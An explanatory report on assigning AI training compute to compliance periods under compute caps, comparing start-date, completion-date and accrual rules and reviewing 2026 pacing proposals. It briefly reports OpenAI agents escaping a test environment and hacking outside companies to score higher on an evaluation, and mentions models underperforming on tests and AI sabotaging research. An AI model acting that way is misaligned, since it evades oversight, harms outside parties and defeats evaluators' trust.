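# Assigning long, continued and split AI training runs to compliance periods under compute caps

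## Compute caps, compliance periods and training runs

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation, or compute, that an AI developer may use to train models. Compute attracts regulators because they can count it, leading models need a great deal of it, and more of it tends to produce a more capable model. A cap can be set separately for each compliance period, the span over which the regulator compares a developer's use with its allowance. For example, each developer might get an allowance for a calendar year that grows at a fixed rate from one year to the next.

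A developer may start a training run in October and finish it in February, train a two-year-old model further, or split one large job into several smaller ones. A periodic cap needs a rule for assigning the compute to compliance periods in each of these cases, and the choice of rule can decide whether the developer has complied. No government is known to have such a cap in force, so nobody has yet had to apply such a rule.

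### Compute and how to estimate it

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. The similar-looking FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures chip speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

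A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about the size of a short word, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which training can resume. Developers need checkpoints because big clusters of chips break down, but a checkpoint's owner can also release it, shelve it, or resume training from it a year later.

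Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large and varied dataset. Post-training is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. Post-training used to take a small fraction of the compute of pretraining, but the gap has narrowed as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

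Two formulas give the compute of a run. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. It needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models route each token through only part of the network. For those, only the active parameters count.)

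The other formula starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose the developer trains the same hypothetical model on 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. After 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds, the training run has used 4,000 × 5.6 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 FLOP, which is again about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

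The two estimates seldom match this closely in real runs. If the cluster crashes and training resumes from the previous day's checkpoint, the chips repeat a day's work, which the formula based on parameters and tokens doesn't count. That formula also gives only a total, with no dates, while the hardware formula includes time, which matters a good deal for a periodic cap. The run above uses about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so anyone with the cluster's logs can work out how much of that compute was used before New Year.

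Neither formula specifies which compute to count. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, not test runs or post-training, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of the time producing attempts for the software to grade, and a finished model also produces output when customers use it. A cap's rules need to specify whether producing these attempts counts as training.

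### Three limits and a threshold

People who speak of "capping training compute" may have any of three limits in mind.

An allowance covers all the compute a developer uses for training in one compliance period. The regulator adds up this compute, including that used for abandoned runs and small experiments, to get the developer's period total.

A cap on a single run limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, so a developer can comply with it and still use every chip for training all year.

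A lineage ceiling applies to each model separately, regardless of how many others the developer trains. The regulator adds up all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors since the parameters were random. It then compares this lineage total with a ceiling that rises over time.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Each is set at 10²⁶ FLOP for 2027, and so is a reporting threshold. One developer trains two unrelated models during 2027, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each. Another developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and continues training it in 2027 with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

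| Rule, at 10²⁶ FLOP | Two unrelated models in 2027 | A 2026 model, trained further in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for 2027 | Over (1.2 × 10²⁶) | Within (6 × 10²⁵) |
| Cap on a single run | Within | Within, if the further training is a new run |
| Lineage ceiling | Within (6 × 10²⁵ each) | Over (1.2 × 10²⁶) |
| Reporting threshold | No duty | Duty to report, if the law adds up a model's stages |

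For each developer, the allowance and the lineage ceiling give opposite results. Neither developer exceeds the single-run cap. If that cap and the lineage ceiling are set at the same figure, the cap can never be the stricter of the two, because a run's compute always counts toward the lineage total of the model it produces. The single-run cap's result for the second developer also depends on whether further training is defined as a new run or a continuation of the old one.

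A reporting threshold, like a cap, is a number of FLOP in a legal text, but a developer who passes it may go on training. Passing it triggers duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, put the first such threshold into practice, and the EU's AI Act contains another. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is only a rough indicator of risk.

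Rough counting is often good enough for a threshold that serves as a filter. If a regulator overcounts compute by a tenth, some developer files an unnecessary report, but the same error under a cap can stop a training run. Dates also matter less for a threshold, because a model's total compute crosses it once and stays above it, so timing only affects when the duty begins.

### Why a growth limit needs dates

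Growth is measured between periods, so a limit on growth is meaningless until someone assigns compute to periods. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, plus 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one job around the turn of the year. If the regulator assigns that job to 2027, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP in both years, so there is no growth. Assigning the same job to 2028 makes the totals 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is fourfold growth, even though the developer did the same computation at the same times.

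Fixing the schedule of caps in advance helps somewhat. A law could allow a developer 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, 2 × 10²⁶ in 2028 and 4 × 10²⁶ in 2029, regardless of how much compute it had used before. The cap would then no longer depend on the developer's past use, but every operation would still have to be assigned to a year.

The tighter the cap schedule, the more developers will care which year a run is assigned to, and any schedule that slows compute growth will be tight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that compute for notable and frontier models grew by 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If allowances doubled each year, a developer that used its full allowance in 2027 and wanted to keep growing fourfold a year would want twice its allowance in 2028 and four times its allowance in 2029. The gap would grow faster under a stricter limit, such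 as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (about 58% growth). With gaps like these, moving a large run from one year's account to the next would be worth a lot of money to a developer.

Three situations make the assignment hard:

- **Crossing.** One run begins in one compliance period and ends in another.
- **Continuing.** A developer trains a model further from an earlier checkpoint, whose own compute belongs to a past period and perhaps to a different company.
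- **Splitting.** A developer carries out what is really one training effort as several nominally separate runs, each within a limit.

They can occur together. A developer that pauses a run in December and resumes from the checkpoint in January has arguably done all three.

### The debate up to December 2026

Limits on the pace of AI development became a mainstream subject in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause model training and that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

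A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported the early count of signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the count later reached 1,386. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They set no cap and named no unit or period. The natural reading, also given in the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that they were asking for preparation and not for a change of pace now. That probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the statement.

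Attempts to say what pacing would consist of followed quickly. Within about a week the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had offered four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (70%, for example) and for openly published safety research (25%);
- a ban on using recently trained models in AI research, perhaps any that finished training less than nine months earlier;
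- a ceiling on the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company.

In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The term "pacing" was by then popular but still vague, and in November Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what it meant or how to implement it.

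Larsen and Dean (2026) give the most detailed answer so far in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would have companies disclose how they divide their compute among uses, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does most AI research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a disclosure every two weeks.

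Unlike an allowance, this periodic compute limit restricts a share of compute, so a company that doubles its stock of chips can double its capabilities work and remain at 15%. The limit covers experiments, data generation and much internal use of models, as well as training. The records it requires are close to those a yearly allowance would need. Dean and Larsen want each logged job to include its chip type, GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and time window. If a regulator also knew the chips' peak speeds and utilisation, it could use such a log to calculate how many FLOP each job used and when.

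Amodei (2026) returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects stopping or pausing AI development and outlines legislation based on five principles, including pacing in general and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future frontier models. The limit includes dates but no quantity of compute.

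Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but has more confidence in caps on compute for AI research. In Lifland's modelling, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Under a yearly allowance, a six-week delay beginning in late November would also mean that the start of the run counted against the next year's allowance.

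*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion in Congress by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a growth limit. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably use this power to set a yearly compute allowance. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

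As of 5 December 2026, no law or bill is known to give developers a periodic allowance of training compute, and none of the pacing proposals above contains one. If CAISI set an allowance under the SAFE draft, it would have to decide how to treat runs that cross compliance periods, are continued or are split.

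## Dating one run that crosses a period boundary

The simplest case is a single run, trained from random parameters, that begins in one year and ends in the next. Such runs would be common. If start dates are spread evenly over the calendar, half of six-month runs and three quarters of nine-month runs cross a year end. The research group Epoch AI projects that training times for frontier language models will reach about nine months by around 2027.

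### Three ways to charge a run

Think of a run as a rate of computation that changes over time. Let r(t) be the rate at time t, in FLOP a month, and let s and f be the moments when the run starts and finishes. The run's total compute, C, is the rate added up over its whole length:

C = ∫ r(t) dt, from s to f

Each rule turns this run into a charge against a compliance period, here called period k.

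| Rule | Charge to period k |
|---|---|
| Start-date rule | C if s falls in period k, otherwise 0 |
| Completion-date rule | C if f falls in period k, otherwise 0 |
| Accrual rule | ∫ r(t) dt over the part of period k between s and f |

The total compute charged to a developer for a period must stay within the developer's allowance. All of these rules count every operation in a finished run exactly once, and they give the same result for a run that fits inside one period.

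A hypothetical developer has an allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in year one and 1.58 × 10²⁷ FLOP in year two, an increase of 0.2 orders of magnitude. It trains one model at a steady 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month from 1 October to 31 March, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table shows the same run with the year-two allowance cut to 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Rule | Charge to year one | Charge to year two | Year two allows 1.58 × 10²⁷ | Year two allows 0.8 × 10²⁷ |
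|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-date | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0 | Breach in year one | Breach in year one |
| Completion-date | 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | Lawful | Breach in year two |
| Accrual | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | Lawful | Lawful |

Under the start-date rule, the run exceeds the year-one allowance by 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of the year-two allowance. Under the completion-date rule, it fits easily within the larger year-two allowance but exceeds the smaller one by 50%. Only the accrual rule permits the run with either year-two allowance.

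But accrual isn't always the more lenient rule. Suppose the developer had also used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on smaller runs between January and September of year one. Accrual would bring the year-one total to 1.2 × 10²⁷, a breach. The completion-date rule would leave that total at 6 × 10²⁶ and charge the big run to year two, where it would fit within the larger allowance. The developer could even use the full year-one allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ on runs that finish in year one, and another 6 × 10²⁶ that year on the big run. It would then do 60% more training computation in year one than the allowance, without a breach. Accrual prevents this because it charges each year for the computation done in that year.

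One weakness of accrual is that it permits larger single runs. A developer that used both years' allowances on one run across the boundary could train a model with 2.58 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas either date rule would limit any one run to a single year's allowance. A regulator more worried about the largest model than about total compute use would therefore want a lineage ceiling alongside accrual.

The regulator also cannot apply accrual by counting days. Suppose half the chips arrive late, and the developer trains at 10²⁶ FLOP a month through December and at 3 × 10²⁶ from January. The total is still 1.2 × 10²⁷ and half the days still fall in each year, but the charges are now 0.3 × 10²⁷ and 0.9 × 10²⁷. Year two therefore exceeds its reduced allowance of 0.8 × 10²⁷, but dividing the total by days would charge it only 0.6 × 10²⁷ and miss the breach.

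### How developers would respond

Nobody has watched developers respond to such a cap, but some responses are easy to predict from the arithmetic.

A developer can easily change a run's completion date. Suppose the example run had begun on 1 July and was due to finish on 31 December. Its 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would count toward year one and exceed that year's allowance. If the developer keeps 1% of the cluster training for one more day, this adds about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.01% of the run, and all of the run's compute counts toward year two, where 1.58 × 10²⁷ FLOP is available. When allowances grow every year, a developer can use the same delay at any year end to get a larger allowance. A developer might also never declare the run finished, in which case its compute would never count against any allowance.

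Shrinking allowances give a developer a reason to declare a run finished sooner. It could do so in December, count the compute used so far against that year's larger allowance, and call the January work post-training or a new run. Never declaring the run finished would still benefit the developer more, if the law allowed it. A drafter could prevent this by treating every run as finished after, say, 12 months or when anyone first puts the model to use, whichever comes first.

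Under a start-date rule with growing allowances, the developer would do better to delay a large run until January. In the example, waiting three months makes the run lawful because all 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP then falls under the year-two allowance. The wait slows training, which is presumably the purpose of the cap. But the developer could avoid the delay by starting in October anyway and calling the first three months a pilot. The pilot then uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the year-one allowance, and the "real" run starts in January.

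If allowances are shrinking, the start-date rule rewards a developer for starting a run early and leaving it open-ended. The developer could start training on a handful of chips in late December, state no final size, and add the rest of the cluster in January. All the compute the run uses would count toward year one. A developer that had used none of its year-one allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP could then spend that amount on the December run during year two, plus the year-two allowance of 0.8 × 10²⁷ on a new run, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁷. Without the open run, the unused year-one allowance would have expired. If the run grows too large even for the year-one allowance, the regulator may find out long after closing that year's accounts.

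Under accrual, a developer can change how much compute is charged to each year only by changing when it trains. It has reason to train slowly in December and fast in January if allowances are growing, and to rent extra chips and rush as much of the run as possible into December if they are shrinking. A regulator who wants a slower pace won't welcome the rush, but the supply of chips limits it, and each year's figure stays accurate. Under all three rules, if unused allowance expires on 31 December, a developer may be tempted to use the remainder on training it would not otherwise have done.

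Anthropic's six-week delay moved a run's start date across a year end for reasons other than compliance accounting. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. A start-date rule would have moved the entire run to the 2027 account, whereas an accrual rule would have moved only the computation planned for November and December. Under a completion-date rule, the delay would have changed nothing, assuming the run was going to end in 2027 either way.

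### What counts as a start or a finish

Both date rules depend on events that can be defined in more than one way. A run's start might be the first pilot run, the first update to the final model's parameters, or the day the developer registers the run with the regulator.

Developers run pilots to choose settings and catch bugs before they commit a whole cluster. A pilot's compute counts toward the period total whether or not the pilot sets the run's start date. If it does set the date, a small trial in September can move a run whose main training begins in January into the previous year. If pilots never set the date, developers will relabel the early months of real runs as pilots. The first parameter update seems a better test, because training software can log it. Under that test, a pilot is the start of the final model's run if its parameters carry over into that model, and a separate small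 run if the developer discards them.

Pauses cause trouble under both date rules. Suppose the developer in the example stops the cluster for an hour at midnight on 31 December. If a pause ends a run, there are two runs of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and all three rules permit them, even with the reduced year-two allowance. If a pause never ends a run, the developer can pause one for two years and resume it with its original start date. Resuming training from an old checkpoint raises the same issue on a larger scale. A drafter could set a maximum length for pauses, but it would have to be generous, because clusters break down often and a limit of a few hours would make training after an ordinary repair count as a new run. The accrual rule avoids this problem because r(t) is zero during a pause.

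The finish is harder to define than the start. The end of pretraining is a clear event, but much of what makes a model useful or dangerous comes later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model can compress text. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A finish date at the end of pretraining would also ignore this later training. It would leave the post-training compute without a period, unless the law treated post-training as a separate run.

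The date of the last post-training update would cover those abilities, but a company that keeps improving its models may not know which update is the last. Another candidate is the date when the model is first widely used inside the company. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart in which METR, which evaluates AI models, dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. This date is closer to when a model starts to matter, but an outsider needs the company's records to establish it.

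Anyone can check a public release date, but companies use some models internally for months before release and never release others. Under a completion-date rule tied to release, an unreleased model's compute would never count. More generally, a regulator who looks at compute only when a run finishes would be late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues something similar about safety testing. It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

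### What the regulator can know, and when

A start-date rule fits well with approval in advance, which lets the regulator refuse a run before the developer has spent anything. Published proposals for international agreements already include this kind of licensing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name thresholds. Three of the four would require a licence or monitoring for training above a threshold set between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. All four would prohibit training above a higher threshold, set between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. But the regulator would be approving an estimate, because nobody knows a run's total compute on the day it starts. Chips fail, and a developer may decide to train for longer because the model is still improving.

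Under a completion-date rule, the regulator gets a measured total, but only when the run ends. In the example, that is 31 March, after the cluster has performed all 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If the allowance was 0.8 × 10²⁷, the regulator can fine the developer, restrict use of the model or reduce a later allowance, but it is too late to prevent the excess training.

Accrual needs continuous metering or at least frequent readings. A regulator receiving monthly figures would see 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of October, 4 × 10²⁶ at the end of November and 6 × 10²⁶ at the end of the year, and could warn the developer well before a breach. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would supply most of the data. Their plan converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and estimates how much hardware sat idle. But the regulator would have to trust the logs, because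 existing regimes have no independent technical means of verifying reported training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A limit on processing speed would avoid the dating problem. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which restricts r(t) directly. If the limit applied to all of a developer's chips together, the higher figure would hold the developer to about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in any 12 months, and no run could avoid the limit by crossing a period boundary. The example run, at about 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would be allowed under the higher limit. The drawback is that the regulator would be limiting the size of a developer's computer, even if the developer wanted to use a large one only briefly.

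The dating problem also nearly disappears when jobs are short. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes annual, tradable FLOP allowances for inference (running finished models for consumers). It leaves out training because a blanket cap would be too hard on research. Most customer requests take seconds or minutes, so hardly any of that computation crosses the end of a year, and the obvious method is to count it when it happens.

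### Estimating, metering and correcting

A regulator can combine advance approval with accrual. The developer files an estimate before the run, meters record actual use, and a true-up replaces the estimate with the measured figure after the period closes.

In the example, the year-two allowance is 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In September, the developer files for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half in each year. The regulator checks that both allowances have room and reserves 6 × 10²⁶ in each. Training begins in October, but hardware failures hold the cluster to 90% of the planned compute until the end of December. At the true-up in January, the regulator lowers the year-one charge from 6 × 10²⁶ to the measured 5.4 × 10²⁶. The shortfall of 6 × 10²⁵ moves to year two, where the run now needs 6.6 × 10²⁶.

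If the developer has no other runs planned for year two, this fits within the year-two allowance of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But suppose the developer has already used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of that allowance on another run. Together the two runs need 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the allowance runs out on 31 March, about nine days before the large run would finish, even though the regulator approved that run and the developer estimated its compute honestly.

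If a run is merely late, a simple remedy is available: the regulator could let the developer carry forward compute that it reserved for the run but did not use, for that run only. The true-up freed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of year-one allowance, which is exactly the shortfall. Computation in year two would slightly exceed the published allowance, but the two-year total would not change.

A run that exceeds its estimate has no such reserve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that would automatically halt a run about to exceed its authorised limit. The developer could save a checkpoint and resume when the next allowance begins, but in the example that means waiting nine months to do nine days of training, and the model might be out of date by then. The developer would probably prefer to stop another run, if one were still in progress.

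The regulator could instead let the run finish and deduct the excess from the following year's allowance. If it deducted only one FLOP for each FLOP of excess, a developer would lose little by filing a low estimate, especially when allowances are growing. Deducting one and a half or two would discourage that. But if the penalty were too harsh, developers would file inflated estimates and hold allowance they didn't need. The terms for overruns have to make an honest estimate the developer's best option, which probably means penalizing large errors in either direction.

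### The nine-month rule and small updates

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed a rule based on completion dates that would keep models out of AI research until perhaps nine months after they finish training. The rule would restrict how models are used, not the compute that goes into them. The group wants to lengthen the final stretch to very powerful AI and delay when AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. It also expects that the public would often get a model before the company could use it in its own AI research. Auditors would enforce the rule by looking at what a model was doing and deciding whether it counted as AI research.

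A compute cap with a completion-date rule and growing allowances gives a developer a reason to finish a run late, because the run is then charged to a year with a larger allowance. A waiting period, such as the nine-month rule, reverses that incentive because finishing late postpones the day when the company may use the model. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute cap with a waiting period, though their cap limits a share of compute and needs no finish date. If a law paired a waiting period with a yearly allowance under a completion-date rule, it could use a single finish date for both, and a developer who delayed the finish to gain allowance would have to wait longer to use the model.

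The proposal doesn't define when training finishes. It refers variously to models that "finished training" long enough ago, models "trained at least 9 months ago" and models that are "at least X months old". If a model's pretraining ends on 1 March and its post-training ends on 1 August, a 9-month wait would let the company use it for research from 1 December counting from the end of pretraining, or from 1 May the following year counting from the end of post-training. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be quite difficult to draw the line at the end of training.

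Updates to a finished model make dating it harder still. Suppose post-training ends on 1 March 2027, so the company may use the model for research from 1 December. On 15 November its engineers find a security flaw and spend a day fine-tuning the model to fix it. If any change to the parameters restarts the nine-month wait, the company can't use the repaired model for research until 15 August 2028, which gives it a strong reason not to fix the flaw. But if changes never restart the wait, the company could declare a half-trained model finished in March, put it through eight months of reinforcement learning, and in December use a far stronger model that is still dated March.

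A drafter might exempt updates below some size, for instance 1% of the compute used to train the model so far. The limit would have to apply to all updates since the finish date combined, because otherwise a company could make 50 small updates that were each exempt.

Another approach is to compare models' capabilities. Amodei's waiting period would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which should exempt a security fix. Under an alternative version of elifland and romeo's rule, a company may use any model that is no more capable than those it trained X months ago. Both rules make the exact finish date less important, but someone has to measure capability reliably, and a company might train a model to underperform on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that, but it still treats a capability threshold as the more complicated option.

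Another option is to date each checkpoint separately. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) favours a scheme in which the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, and then waits a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint internally for anything other than safety testing. Training the same parameters further doesn't count as using them. A small update therefore produces a new checkpoint with its own waiting period, while the old checkpoint's period keeps running, and nobody has to decide when training finished. The company in the example could use the flawed version in December but not the repaired one. annawang would let the auditor release a particular checkpoint early in an emergency, and suggests waits of only 10 to 90 days. A nine-month wait would make the delay to ordinary repairs much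 harder to accept.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would date a run from the model's public release. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) recounts his argument that releasing a model is less risky than using it to build its successor, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't use it for AI research either. Everyone can see the release date, but companies also update models after release, and it would be unclear whether an updated version counted as a new model.

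The treatment of small updates could change how much the rule slows AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that every incremental improvement has to wait. If small updates were exempt, companies could work with more recent models and the delay would presumably be shorter. A rule that covered small updates would preserve more of the delay but also hold up security fixes. The August proposal does not specify whether small updates would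 be exempt.

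## Counting continued and split training

Accrual assigns each operation to a period. It doesn't limit how large one model can become, because a developer can save a checkpoint at the end of one run and start the next run from it. The continued training then builds on all the earlier training, whichever period that took place in.

### Three runs under a single-run cap

Suppose a law limits every run to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP but ignores where a run's starting parameters come from. A developer trains a model from random parameters with 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It then starts a second run of the same size from the first run's last checkpoint, and a third from the second run's last checkpoint. The final model has had 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, although every run stayed under the limit. This works only if stopping and resuming training does the model little harm, and routine restarts after breakdowns suggest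 that it does little.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe the same manoeuvre as a way around reporting thresholds. Instead of training a bigger model from scratch, which would cross the threshold, a developer takes an existing model below the threshold and gives it more general-purpose training, in an amount that is also below the threshold. The developer can also add parameters to the trained model before continuing training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

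A drafter could define a run more broadly, such as by joining runs that follow each other within a month, but developers would then wait five weeks between runs to keep them separate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming ambiguous as developers train in more stages and update models continuously. A lineage total doesn't require a definition of a run, because it counts a checkpoint's compute toward the new model regardless of the checkpoint's age.

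Another possible remedy is a compulsory wait between workloads. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a secure device that would sit beside each AI chip and count its operations. In one example, the device halts any workload at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer must wait three months before loading the old checkpoint into a "new" workload. The paper estimates that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten workloads have only nine gaps between them, so 27 months plus the training time is closer. The wait would limit the compute added to each model to roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year without anyone having to trace the model's history. It would also delay people who continue training a model for harmless reasons.

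### How far accrual lets a model grow

Under accrual, a yearly allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP would stop the developer from doing all three runs in one year, but not from doing one each year. A short derivation gives the size the model could reach. It is this report's own calculation, not a published finding.

Let A be the latest allowance, and suppose allowances have grown by a factor g every year. Last year's allowance was then A/g, and the one before it was A/g². If the developer has spent every allowance on the same model, its lineage total is

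L = A + A/g + A/g² + …

Dividing by g moves every term one place along, so L/g is the same sum without its first term, or L − A. Solving L/g = L − A gives

L = A × g/(g − 1)

At 58% growth, g is 1.585 and the lineage total approaches 2.7 times the latest allowance. The allowance would take another 2.2 years to grow that large, so the model is that far ahead of schedule.

| Yearly growth of the allowance | Limit of the lineage total, in latest allowances | Years ahead of schedule |
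|---|---|---|
| 300% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 58% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 11 | 25 |
| None | No bound | No bound |

The stricter the growth limit, the further a continued model's total compute can exceed it. With a constant allowance of 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the total can grow by that amount every year indefinitely. But if each year's allowance is 80% of the one before, the lineage total can never exceed five times the first allowance.

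If the allowance grows 58% a year, a model needs five years of allowances to reach 90% of the limit, or 2.4 times the latest allowance. The developer would also have to give up all other training, which would be a big change. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They estimate shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods.

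A developer that put 22.6% of each allowance into one model would end up with a lineage total of about 0.6 times the latest allowance. It would need to commit 37% to exceed that allowance. The gap in accrual looks harmless if developers keep these spending habits, but the habits formed without a cap, and a developer short of compute might well cut experiments to protect its main model.

### Published ceilings on ancestry

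*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal modelled on the 2°C climate target, would limit each model's "effective training footprint". The footprint starts with the lineage total, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model composed of several others has the sum of their footprints. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given test score by a factor r, the footprint of any model trained with it is multiplied by r.

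The proposal allows no model to exist in a given year with a footprint above that year's ceiling:

log₁₀(ceiling in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

That gives 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁷ in 2037. Such a ceiling prevents the three-run manoeuvre. If the ceilings in three successive years were 1.0, 1.58 and 2.51 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer doing one run a year could complete the first but would have to stop the second after 0.68 × 10²⁷.

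The adjustment for better methods is the hardest part to administer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling on raw FLOP that rose by 58% a year would let "effective" compute grow almost fivefold a year. But an auditor can't read r from a log, and a developer would dispute any figure that put its model over the limit. In the comments on the 2023 proposal, its author leaned toward limiting raw training compute and adjusting the limit according to a basket of benchmarks. That is easier to audit because the same correction applies to every model.

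The proposal also contains two slightly different ceilings. Its calculation that GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have had to wait until 29 March 2029 assumes that the ceiling rises continuously. But its table of yearly limits sets the ceiling at 2.51 × 10²⁵ FLOP throughout 2029, so GPT-4 would have had to wait until January 2030, nine months later.

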